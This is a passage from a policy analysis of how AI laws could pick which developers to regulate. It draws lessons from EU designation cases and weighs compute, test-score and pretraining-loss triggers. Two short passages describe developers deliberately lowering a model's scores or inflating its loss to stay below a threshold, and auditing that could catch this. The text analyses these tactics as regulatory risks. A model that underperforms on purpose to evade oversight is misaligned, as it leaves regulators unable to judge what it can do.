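| February 2026 | Apple Ads, Apple Maps | Decided within 45 working days |

That makes at least twelve services that met the thresholds but were not designated, compared with 23 that were. So about a third were left off the list, and Samsung and X had no services on it.

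The Commission decided Apple's latest case in only ten weeks. When Apple notified it about Apple Ads and Apple Maps on 27 November 2025, the company argued that neither was an important gateway. The Commission agreed on 5 February 2026, finding that few people in the EU used Apple Maps and that Apple Ads was a very small part of the advertising market.

With a rebuttal procedure this fast, legislators can set a threshold low enough to cover most of the firms they should regulate and let firms covered by mistake contest their designation. The AI Act's rebuttal procedure could perhaps be as fast, because it depends mainly on whether a model is among the most advanced, which test scores could show fairly quickly.

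A regulator with discretion to leave a service off the list can also be sued for doing so. Opera, a Norwegian browser company, sued the Commission for not designating Microsoft's Edge, and the case was still pending in May 2026. Unlike the American financial companies described earlier, which fought only to get off a list, Opera wants a competitor put on one, because the DMA's duties would make Edge compete on more equal terms. An AI developer might instead sue to make a rival bear the same costs.

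### Thirteen months to remove a service

On 5 March 2024 Meta asked the Commission to remove the designation of Facebook Marketplace, its classified ads service. It said it had removed business users, leaving only private buyers and sellers. On 23 April 2025, more than 13 months later, the Commission agreed, having found that fewer than 10,000 businesses had used Marketplace in 2024. Waiting for a full year's figures probably explains much of the delay.

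Marketplace was the first service that the Commission had removed. As with GE Capital, which shrank until American regulators released it, one can see the removal as a success, because businesses no longer depended on Marketplace to reach customers. The delay mostly caused Meta some unnecessary compliance work.

A 13-month delay would be long compared with the time some AI companies spend near the front. Inflection lost most of its staff four months after releasing its first near-leading model. A regulator that took over a year to remove such a company from its list would be supervising a business that no longer did the work the law was meant to cover. That would waste officials' time, but a similar delay in adding a new leader would be more serious.

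### What the courts have decided

ByteDance was the first gatekeeper to have a court rule on its challenge to being designated. It argued that TikTok was a challenger to Meta and Google and had no entrenched position. It also pointed out that its EU revenue was below €7.5 billion and that its high market value came mainly from its Chinese business. The General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, dismissed the case in July 2024. It found that TikTok had grown very quickly in the EU since 2018, to about half the size of Facebook or Instagram, and had kept growing after Meta and Google launched competing short-video services.

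ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. On 15 October 2026 Advocate General Biondi, who advises the court but does not bind it, recommended dismissing the appeal. The court has not yet ruled. Schrepel (2026), in *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past*, explains that under the opinion, a company's arguments would have to cast doubt on the presumption with a "high degree of plausibility" and have no easily identifiable weaknesses. If they did, the Commission would have to open an investigation. The company would have to submit all its evidence with its notification, so it couldn't improve its case later in court.

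Schrepel criticises this as the reverse of ordinary EU competition law, where the authority must prove its case and the company may bring new evidence to court. The criticism is fair, but the reversal also makes the procedure quick. An AI regulator that had to prove that each developer was at the frontier could easily spend a year on each, as the American council did with MetLife.

In June 2026, the General Court upheld Meta's designation for Messenger but annulled the one for Marketplace, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court annuls the decision designating Meta as a gatekeeper* (2026). The Commission had used only data from the three years before the designation. It had ignored changes that Meta made to Marketplace at the end of July 2023, about five weeks before the decision, as PwC's *General Court annuls decision designating Meta as gatekeeper as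 regards Marketplace* explains. The court also found that the Commission had not given adequate reasons. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *General Court partially annuls Meta’s designation as a gatekeeper under the DMA* concludes that officials must analyse each service individually.

The ruling had little practical effect, because the Commission had already removed Marketplace from its list. It matters more as a warning to other regulators that a court can overturn a designation based on a formula that uses past data if the firm has since changed. This is a particular risk with AI developers, which change faster than marketplaces do.

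Apple lost its case the following month. It had argued that its app stores for different devices were separate services, which would have put the smaller ones below the user thresholds. Xinhua's *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act* (2026) reports that the General Court treated them as one service because they all connect app developers with users. An AI developer could make a similar argument about closely related models that are each just below a compute threshold.

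The judgments on Apple and Meta came almost three years after the designations. The companies had to comply in the meantime because suing the Commission doesn't suspend its decision. ByteDance asked for a suspension, but a judge refused in February 2024. Without a similar rule for AI, a developer could use a lawsuit to delay its duties through several generations of models.

### No category for generative AI

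The DMA came into force on 1 November 2022, four weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The ten kinds of service it covers do not include generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. The Commission can investigate and propose an amendment to add a new kind, but the EU's legislators would have to pass it.

The Act covers AI features built into a listed service, such as the AI answers in Google's search engine, but not a company that only sells access to a chatbot, however many people use it. Of the nine developers with the best scores on Epoch AI's index in mid-2026, only Google and Meta are gatekeepers.

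Legal scholars disagree about whether generative AI needs its own category in the Act. *Will the EU Designate AI Under the Digital Markets Act?* (Kirkwood, 2025) reports that Ayşe Gizem Yaşar and her co-authors argue it does, because access to computing power and an early start already protect the strongest companies, and because the Act can't stop gatekeepers from bundling chatbots with their other products unless chatbots are a listed service. Alba Ribera Martínez argues that most of the Act's rules do not fit a standalone chatbot, and that the rule against combining personal data would come too late because a developer would already have trained its model by the time the Commission designated it. She would instead use existing categories such as cloud computing or virtual assistants.

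Her point about timing would apply equally to a safety law that counted users, because the count would come too late for any duty about training.

The Commission had to review the Act by May 2026 and received more than 450 contributions. *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes* (Kirkwood, 2026) describes three groups of contributors with different views on AI. One wanted the Commission to enforce the existing rules strictly against gatekeepers that build AI into their services, another wanted a new category for AI, and a smaller group thought any intervention would be premature.

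The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), published on 28 April, concluded that the Digital Markets Act did not need amending. However, the Commission promised to assess whether some AI services are virtual assistants, a category that the Act has included from the beginning but under which no service has been designated. The Act defines a virtual assistant as software that responds to questions or tasks by giving access to other services or controlling connected devices. An AI agent that books a flight on an airline's website would probably qualify, but a chatbot that only answers questions might not.

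The Commission has also used the Act to help AI companies that are not gatekeepers, such as OpenAI. In January 2026 it opened proceedings to specify how Google must make Android work with rival AI services and share search data with competitors.

### ChatGPT joins a different list

The EU designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under another law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), on 31 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The DSA imposes extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. They must assess and reduce risks such as illegal content and harm to children or elections. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with these duties.

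The DSA could apply to ChatGPT first because it has no three-year test. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search function had about 41 million monthly users in the EU for the six months to March 2025, just below the DSA's threshold, and about 120 million for the following six months, well over twice the threshold. Although the figure came from OpenAI, the Commission took another ten months to designate the service. By then the number had reached 159.1 million (Vermeulen and Lemoine 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*).

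That number covers only people who use ChatGPT to search the web. Many conversations involve no search, and Vermeulen and Lemoine say it is unclear whether the chat function will ever be designated separately, though they argue that OpenAI may still have to assess it as a system related to the search engine. Either way, the law regulates a product that the public uses and does not cover a model that OpenAI uses only internally.

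Vermeulen and Lemoine also think that a DMA designation of ChatGPT as a search engine "no longer looks far-fetched", though it would be a harder test. There is no sign that the Commission has opened such a case. OpenAI's market value is far above €75 billion, so the main obstacle under the numerical test is the need for three years with enough users. If 2025 was the first such year for ChatGPT's search function, the third would end in December 2027. OpenAI would have until the end of February 2028 to notify the Commission, which would decide by about early May. The duties would begin in November 2028, six years after ChatGPT's release.

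### Two cloud services that the numbers missed

The Act has covered cloud computing from the start, but for three years the Commission designated no cloud service. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has about 28% of the world market and Microsoft's Azure 21%, according to *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* (Kirkwood, 2026). Neither met the Act's user thresholds, because cloud providers sell mostly through contracts with organisations, and the individuals behind each contract are hard to count. The legislators had applied thresholds suited to consumer services to a business service.

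AI developers would present the same difficulty. Some earn most of their money from businesses that build the developer's model into products, so counting direct users would understate how many people depend on the model. A developer that kept its best model for its own use would have no outside users of that model to count.

The European Commission opened investigations into AWS and Azure on 18 November 2025, told the companies its preliminary view on 25 June 2026 and designated both services on 8 December. Its *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* describes them as the two largest cloud providers in the EU, with a leading position that has lasted nearly two decades. The Commission found that proprietary technical features make it hard for customers to leave, and that heavy investment in AI services reinforces the companies' position.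 Amazon and Microsoft were already gatekeepers, so the number of gatekeepers stays at seven.

A third investigation covers whether the Act's duties suit cloud services. According to Kirkwood's account of the April review, the investigation is expected to end in May 2027, only a month before AWS and Azure must comply. Officials wrote many of the duties with app stores and social networks in mind, and Kirkwood finds few that apply easily to cloud computing. So companies can be correctly listed and still face rules that don't fit them.

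The cloud cases are a fair test of designation by judgement, and the result is mixed. The Commission corrected a failure of its own thresholds without new legislation. But it took almost 13 months to decide that two companies with about half the world market qualified as gatekeepers, and their duties will begin more than a year and a half after the investigations opened. In a case against a two-year-old AI laboratory, the Commission would have much less evidence, and the company would have better arguments against designation.

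### Britain's version

The United Kingdom has a smaller list and adds firms to it only after an investigation. Under a 2024 Act, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can find that a firm has "strategic market status" in a particular digital activity. The firm must have substantial and entrenched market power, a position of strategic significance, and either worldwide revenue above £25 billion or UK revenue above £1 billion. Exceeding a revenue threshold does not create a presumption that a firm has this status.

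The CMA normally has nine months to decide whether to designate a firm, and a designation lasts five years. It designated Google in general search on 10 October 2025, then Apple and Google in mobile platforms on 22 October. The search designation covers the AI-generated answers in Google's results but not its Gemini assistant, which the CMA said it would keep under review.

The CMA must look at least five years ahead to decide whether market power is entrenched. That is reasonable for search, which Google has led for two decades. For AI, a regulator in 2023 would have had to forecast which companies would still matter in 2028, and a forecast that included Inflection would have been wrong within months.

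### What an AI list could borrow

The DMA's three-year test makes sense for competition law. The harm from a dominant platform builds up gradually, as rivals lose customers and businesses lose bargaining power. The law is meant to help young challengers, so there is good reason to leave them alone until they have clearly become entrenched. A safety law has to treat newcomers differently, because a laboratory can build a dangerous model in its second year, even if it has few customers.

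Most of the procedure does not depend on the three-year test, and dropping the test would make duties begin much sooner. Suppose an AI law used the DMA's steps but replaced the user figures with a test of how good a company's best model was. xAI released Grok 3, its first near-leading model, in February 2025. With a three-year test, xAI's duties would begin in November 2028. Without one, xAI would notify the regulator by April 2025, the regulator would decide in late June, and the duties would begin in late December 2025. Under the bank regulators' timetable, they would begin in January 2028.

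Dropping the test would also let in companies that soon stop being leading developers. Inflection released Inflection-2 in November 2023. If it had notified at the deadline, the regulator would have designated it in late March 2024, about a week after Microsoft hired most of its staff. Under the DSA, the Commission must end a designation once a service has stayed below 45 million users for a full year, and it removed the adult site Stripchat on that basis in 2025. A similar one-year rule would eventually have released Inflection and might have kept Meta on the list through its weak year.

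The seriousness of the three-year problem depends on which developers the law is meant to cover. Google and OpenAI would easily pass a three-year test, and Anthropic would pass it at the start of 2027, three years after it became a leader. A government that cared only about the largest American developers could accept the delay to keep the list stable. For DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, the same test would delay any duties until 2028, when they might have fallen behind again or become leaders.

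The DMA's provision for companies that are about to become entrenched would let a regulator impose lighter duties early, but it depends on officials correctly predicting which companies will succeed. In mid-2023, Inflection had just raised $1.3 billion and had signed the White House commitments, while DeepSeek was a hedge fund's new project. An official predicting then would almost certainly have chosen Inflection. The Commission has had this power since 2023, in markets that are easier to predict, and has never used it.

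The parts of the DMA that require no prediction would transfer best to AI rules: the company's duty to notify, the short deadline for a decision, the presumption that stands unless the company rebuts it, and the published list, which the AI Act's systemic-risk rules still lack. All of them depend on a number that a company can calculate about itself and that separates the leaders from everyone else. User counts served this purpose for social networks but not for cloud services. For AI, the EU has used 10^25 FLOP of training compute instead.

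## Does training compute still identify the leading developers?

When EU legislators agreed on the 10^25 FLOP threshold in December 2023, only four known models exceeded it, by Kumar and Manning's count. Since then, developers have trained many more models at that scale, so a fixed threshold covers more models each year. But better methods let developers build strong models with less compute, so the same threshold may miss some of the best ones.

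### How many models a fixed threshold catches

Kumar and Manning forecast in April 2025 how many models would exceed various training-compute thresholds by the end of 2028. They fitted their trends to 296 models from 2017 to 2023 in Epoch AI's database of notable models. They left out 2024 because the database lags releases by some months.

They first projected the world's total compute for AI. One analysis put its growth at 3.4-fold a year, while the database suggested 6.3-fold. They gave the lower figure three times the weight, for an average of about 4.1-fold. They then assumed that developers would use 40% of this compute to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028, with the rest going to experiments and to answering users.

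Finally, they divided the training compute among models of different sizes. In the historical data, when models were grouped into tenfold size ranges, each group had received roughly ten times as much compute in total as the group below it. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90% of the compute. The largest model's share had varied a lot, so they let it range from 5% to 50% and ran the calculation 1,000 times. The table gives the median result, with the 90% interval in brackets.

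| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total models above 10^25 FLOP by year end | 23 (18–27) | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Total models above 10^26 FLOP by year end | 0 | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest run | 31 (23–39) | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

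The median for the frontier-connected threshold, in the last row, stays at 14 to 16 models a year from 2025. The other two rows are not directly comparable with it because they count all models released so far. Subtracting one year's median from the next gives about 22 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and 48 in 2028. So by 2028 the fixed threshold would cover about three times as many new models a year as the frontier-connected one, a much smaller gap than comparing 165 with 15 suggests.

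Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell within the predicted range. This is only modest support, because they had fitted the method to the same years and some ranges were very wide. For models above 10^23 FLOP in 2023, the predicted range was 36 to 128, and the actual count was 54.

A month later, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) made a similar forecast by projecting spending on the largest computing cluster and the number of notable models released each year. It identified xAI's Grok 3, from February 2025, as the first model in the database above 10^26 FLOP. It forecast about 30 such models by the start of 2027, close to Kumar and Manning's 24, and 80 a year later, well above their 47. For 2030, its scenarios ranged from 61 to 528. Both forecasts use the same database, so their agreement about 2026 does not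 independently confirm either one.

Epoch AI's list from mid-2025 has 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that might have been. Only two exceed 10^26 FLOP: Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26.

### Thirty-three models from twelve developers

Those 33 models came from only 12 developers. OpenAI had eight, Google six and Anthropic five, which together made up more than half. The others included Inflection, which had stopped competing to build leading models a year earlier, and the Saudi oil company Aramco, which few people would call a leading AI developer. A regulator that supervised firms rather than individual models would have had at most 12 to oversee from this list, and one safety framework could cover all eight of OpenAI's models.

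At the same ratio of models to developers, 165 models would mean about 60 developers. The number could be much lower if the leaders keep releasing several models a year, or higher if cheaper chips bring in newcomers. Kumar and Manning expect more developers to train at the largest scale, but they forecast only the number of models, and Epoch AI left forecasting the number of developers to future work.

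The count also depends on how a model is defined. Epoch AI counts training runs, so two releases built on the same pre-trained model count once, but a law might count them separately. Kumar and Manning add that the EU and the US would not regulate models offered only in China, and that the AI Act might not cover video generators, which make up three of the 33. But the Act can cover companies that modify someone else's model. The totals also include old models that their developers may have withdrawn.

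The forecasts are therefore a stronger objection to duties that apply to each model than to a threshold that only identifies firms. Kumar and Manning suggest either lighter duties for less risky models, with more staff to handle the growing number of models, or a narrower scope.

### Small models that reason

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, one of the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in many written steps before answering. Developers teach this skill mostly through reinforcement learning. The written steps make each answer take much more compute, and training compute thresholds don't count that compute.

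| Model | Release | Estimated training compute | Score on Epoch AI's index | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 128.3 | 117.9–130.6 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | Probably below 10^25 | 136.4 | 130.8–138.0 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 138.7 | 134.5–140.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.4 × 10^25 | 141.6 | 138.1–143.5 |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | Probably below 10^25 | 144.9 | 142.2–146.6 |

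In Epoch AI's comparison of models over time, Grok 3 scored only 2.3 points higher than o1-mini, and their score ranges overlap. Grok 3 took at least 46 times as much training compute, if Epoch AI's figures for both models are right. Seven months after o1-mini, o4-mini clearly beat Grok 3 with a training run about as small as o1-mini's.

The small models use extra compute on every answer, so the comparison doesn't show that OpenAI's training was 46 times as efficient as xAI's. But a law that uses training compute to predict what a model can do still has a problem, because users get the better answers whether the improvement comes from training or from compute used while answering. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have missed the small model but still identified OpenAI, which had trained several models above that level.

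Epoch AI infers some of its training compute estimates, including the one for GPT-4o, from test scores. This inference depends on compute and capability being correlated, so these estimates cannot be used to test that correlation. The estimates for Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are more useful because they are based on hardware, training time and statements about cost.

### What a sixfold gain each year does to a threshold

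Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that it improves about sixfold a year. If a model takes 10^26 FLOP today, an equally capable one would take 10^26 / 6^*t* after *t* years. That figure reaches 10^25 when

6^*t* = 10, so *t* = ln 10 / ln 6 ≈ 1.29 years, or a little over 15 months.

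Suppose a developer trains a model with exactly 10^26 FLOP in January 2027. If the compute needed to match a model falls sixfold a year, another developer could match this one by the end of April 2028 with less than 10^25 FLOP, below both the American and the EU thresholds. Sixfold is at the high end of the estimates. In 2025, Epoch AI cited a range of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. At those rates, the tenfold drop would take between 17 months and almost four years.

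California would struggle to keep its definitions up to date if the compute needed for a given capability fell at the faster rates, because a recommended change normally takes about a year to become law. At the sixfold rate, the compute needed would fall to a sixth in that time.

The arithmetic probably exaggerates what a small laboratory could do. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In his hypothetical example, a technique improves efficiency 1.1-fold at 10^20 FLOP and fourfold at 10^25. A gain that a leading company measures in its largest runs may therefore not carry over to a start-up with a hundredth of the compute.

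The computer scientist Sara Hooker made the general case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that thresholds assume people can predict which abilities appear at which scale. She preferred thresholds that adjust over time and measures that combine compute with other evidence. The later rise of reasoning models strongly supports her point that the relationship changes quickly. Her conclusion that compute thresholds would probably fail to reduce risk is harder to test, because the laws that use them are new and most impose fairly light duties.

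### What Anthropic disclosed

The most direct evidence is Anthropic's disclosure that it trained most of its 2026 models, including some at the frontier, with less than 10^26 FLOP. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, also wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that public estimates of Claude models' compute were usually too high, and that better algorithms drove most of the recent growth in capability.

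The totals include reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong that cites a clarification by McCandlish. California's SB 53 also counts reinforcement learning, so the models are probably below its threshold as the law counts compute.

"Most" leaves room for exceptions. In a reply to the same post, Vladimir Nesov argued that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have exceeded 10^26 FLOP. He guessed that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that newer methods are about three times as efficient, so matching it with those methods would still take around 10^26 FLOP. These are an outsider's guesses, but they fit what Anthropic said.

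If Nesov is right, California's threshold still identifies Anthropic as a frontier developer, though most of the company's 2026 models fall below it. The threshold would miss a rival that matched those models but never trained a larger one. It classifies a company by its largest training run, which may not have produced its best model.

The disclosure also affects the forecasts. Kumar and Manning, like Epoch AI, assumed that compute would keep spreading across models as it had in the past. If leading developers now get frontier results from smaller runs, fewer models may exceed 10^26 FLOP than either forecast suggests. That would reduce regulators' workload, but only because the threshold would miss models they wanted to cover.

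### Lowering the threshold

The simplest response is to lower the threshold. In October 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote that a draft federal bill with a 10^25 FLOP threshold, which he attributed to Anthropic, would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). In late November he added that leading models used roughly 10^27 FLOP, about 100 times the threshold, and that the costs would fall on smaller developers (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

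Anthropic has disclosed that some of its frontier models used less than 10^27 operations, ten times the proposed threshold, which weakens the comparison with that figure. Sacks has a better point about growth, since Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2028 has twice as many models above 10^25 as above 10^26.

A compute threshold would have to keep falling to cover the same capability as algorithms improve, and the price of each FLOP is falling too. If algorithms become six times as efficient and a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing each year, the cost of a given capability drops about 8.4-fold a year. A training run that cost $39 million would cost under $5 million a year later. A threshold that followed this decline would reach companies with much smaller budgets every year. A law aimed at a fixed level of danger would need such a threshold, but it would soon cover far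 more firms than the leaders.

### Tying the threshold to the largest run

Under Kumar and Manning's version of a frontier-connected threshold, a regulator would look up the largest training run at the start of each three-month period. The rule would then cover any new model that used at least a tenth as much compute. This keeps the number of covered models steady by design.

Grok 3 was the largest run on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, which would have put the threshold at 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Six of the 25 models with numerical estimates reached it, and they came from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, a sensible list of American leaders for the time. But the threshold would have left out Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored higher than Grok 3 with about a fourteenth of the compute. Even that exclusion is uncertain, because Epoch AI's range for the model runs from 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP.

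A single unusual run can also move the threshold abruptly. Before Grok 3, the largest run with an estimate was Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10^25, so Grok 3 would have raised the threshold ninefold. Epoch AI treats 100 days as a typical length for the largest training runs, so a developer could start training under one threshold and finish under another. A regulator could avoid this by applying the threshold in force when the run began. It would also need developers to report how much compute their largest runs used, since most keep this secret.

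The bigger limitation is that a frontier-connected threshold rises while the compute needed for a given capability falls. Epoch AI's median forecast has the compute used in the largest training run growing 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, a model that sets the record drops below a tenth of the new record in about 18 months, though it has not become safer. This kind of threshold therefore suits a law about the newest models but poorly suits one about models above a fixed level of danger. Kumar and Manning similarly say the choice depends on whether risk comes from a model's absolute compute or its compute relative to the frontier.

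### Counting all of a firm's compute

Another reply is to measure the developer's total compute, including experiments and smaller training runs. The cluster of 10,000 chips from the earlier example can perform about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. A company could use it for ten training runs of 10^25 FLOP without any model reaching 10^26, but a company-wide threshold of 10^26 FLOP per year would cover that company.

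This measure should hold up better as training becomes more efficient. A company that learns to train the same model with a sixth of the compute can use the freed chips for more research, so it has little reason to switch them off. Kaplan credits algorithms with most of the recent progress but still describes compute as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

Outsiders can already roughly estimate how much computing capacity developers use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) does so for five leading developers, regardless of who owns the chips. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that developers also keep their own records, logging every workload in chip-hours with its user, model and purpose. They argue that strong audits could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat.

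Dean and Larsen designed the log to verify a slowdown, in which companies would move compute from improving AI to serving customers. Regulators deciding whom a law covers need only a company's total compute, which is easier to check. But the total includes compute used for customers, so it could cover a company with a popular product and no frontier research. Counting only research compute would fix that but lead to arguments about what counts as research. Like a spending threshold, a total would also miss a small company with exceptionally good methods.

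Heim and Koessler replied that compute should only be a first filter, with tests deciding which models face the serious duties. This works if the threshold is low enough to catch the models that need testing. A threshold of 10^26 operations would have exempted most of Anthropic's 2026 models from testing. The EU's threshold is lower, and its officials can also designate models below it, but for those they need other evidence of what a model can do.

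### Using test scores as the trigger

A law could cover any model that scores above a set threshold on a capability index such as Epoch AI's, however much compute it took to train. This would have covered o1-mini and o4-mini, but the scores have wide margins of error. A threshold of 135 points would have covered o1-mini, which scored 136.4, although its uncertainty range extended down to 130.8. The range for Meta's 2024 model Llama 3 70B was 94 to 125, a spread equivalent to more than two years of progress at the recent rate.

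Scores also lack a true unit. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody has a scale on which one more point always means the same improvement, as one more degree Celsius always means the same change in temperature. A rule covering every model "within ten points of the best" would need such a scale. A rule with a fixed minimum score needs only a reliable ranking, so Lewis's criticism applies less to it, but it would cover too many models as all models improve.

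Model capabilities are also getting harder to measure, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in METR's November assessment of abilities that could speed up AI research. A regulator would have to replace its tests regularly, and each replacement could change which models qualified.

A developer near the legal threshold could also deliberately lower its scores to avoid regulation. At present companies want high scores, and Meta even entered a specially tuned model on a leaderboard. To score lower, a developer could train a model to fail certain questions or give the test version less time to reason. The same model can perform differently with a different reasoning budget, so Epoch AI's entries specify settings such as a budget of 32,000 tokens. A law would have to specify the settings and let an outside tester run the model.

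### Using pretraining loss as the trigger

Two leading developers have recently published a different measure, pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts unseen text before it undergoes reinforcement learning. Testers take the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then average the results over the whole text. This average is the loss, also called log-perplexity. With natural logarithms, a model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69.

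In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed loss as a shared measure for comparing developers. He suggested that companies agree on limits, defined partly by loss, that none would cross until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. He expected "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70.

Loss data on 13 models, all tested on code that OpenAI had kept out of training, show how fast a compute threshold can go out of date. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that a commentator at METR who writes as Tenobrus called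 loss "directionally much better than just compute", because much of the acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

Loss would have one practical advantage over test scores as a legal trigger. Developers can watch it fall during training, so a company could notify a regulator before the model was finished, although compute still gives an earlier warning.

But loss leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. At the recent pace of about 14 points a year, that gap represents some 19 months of progress. A loss trigger that missed GPT-4o would have missed o3 as well. Lorica also reports Anthropic's warning that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more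 out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

Loss is also hard to compare between companies. David Manheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (2026) points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000-word passage equally well, each with a total loss of 910. If one company splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,800, their average losses are 0.70 and 0.51, and the second company's model looks far more capable. Dividing by the number of characters would remove this distortion if every company used the same text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could build a shared test set fairly easily.

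They worry more about cheating. Their deliberately crude example is a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its loss is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. A subtler version would need to spoil only a few predictions. If a model with a loss of 0.69 gave the correct token a probability of 10^-30 once in every thousand predictions, its average loss would rise to about 0.76. At OpenAI's rate of improvement before 2026, that increase would hide about three years of progress.

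Larsen and colleagues think that auditors who read the training code and data would notice obvious tricks. Auditors could also briefly retrain the model to recover abilities that its developer had hidden. Some cases would be harder to judge, such as a company that trains its models to predict several tokens at once and can claim a good technical reason for it.

Their other main objection is that companies would keep finding better methods under a limit on loss, and could use them all at once if the limit ended. That objection applies to a cap on development. A loss trigger that only brought a developer under a law would not hold anyone back, and duties lighter than a cap would also reduce the incentive to cheat. Applying the trigger would still require access to the model as it was before reinforcement learning, which companies with closed models seldom release, so outsiders would find it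 harder to check loss than to check how many chips a developer had rented.

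## Which developers each rule would have caught

Test scores and pretraining loss aren't yet ready for use in choosing which firms to regulate, so a legislature writing a rule now would mostly select firms by name, company accounts or training compute. Applying five such rules to the same companies on the same dates shows how much the results differ.

- The 2023 list covers the seven companies that signed the White House commitments on 21 July 2023, as if Congress had written their names into law that day and never changed them.
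- The revenue rule covers a developer that, together with its affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year.
- The research rule is Ball and Ramakrishnan's. It covers a company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research last year or plans to this year.
- The 10^25 rule covers a company that has trained one model with more than 10^25 FLOP.
- The hybrid rule is California's upper tier, which requires both a model above 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue.

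Three companies were at or near the front on the dates chosen: OpenAI when it released GPT-4 in March 2023, DeepSeek when it released R1 in January 2025, and xAI when it released Grok 3 in February 2025. A good rule would have covered them immediately. It would have left out Inflection just after its staff left for Microsoft in March 2024, and SpaceX in February 2025, a year before it bought xAI. Safe Superintelligence is harder to judge because in July 2026 it had billions of dollars but no released model, so outsiders could not tell how good its work was.

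### Revenue, spending and compute on each date

Few of the figures come from audited accounts. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* notes that none of the leading developers was an independent listed company when the paper appeared, and that DeepSeek is based in a country without strong public reporting rules. Epoch AI's database of AI companies relies on company statements and press reports, and Epoch AI warns that no single figure in it is completely reliable. The dates in brackets show when each estimate or its underlying figures appeared.

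| Company and date | Revenue | Research spending | Largest training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2023 | $28 million in 2022 (August 2023) | At most about $545 million in 2022 (January 2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, range 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25 (by mid-2025) |
| Inflection, March 2024 | Little or none (March 2024) | About $350 million a year for its planned chips (November 2023) | About 10^25 FLOP (November 2023) |
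| DeepSeek, January 2025 | Probably well under $205 million a year (March 2025) | Roughly $400 million a year for servers alone (January 2025) | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP (December 2024) |
| xAI, February 2025 | Under $500 million without affiliates (2025) | About $1.6 billion a year for Grok 3's chips (2025) | 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP (2025) |
| SpaceX, February 2025 | More than $2 billion in 2024 (June 2026) | $3 billion in 2025, on rockets (June 2026) | None known |
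| Safe Superintelligence, July 2026 | None (August 2026) | Unpublished, out of $7 billion raised (August 2026) | Unpublished |

The next table applies the rules. "Left out" means a rule correctly excluded the company, and a question mark means the result rests on a weak estimate.

| Company and date | 2023 list | Revenue rule | Research rule | 10^25 rule | Hybrid rule |
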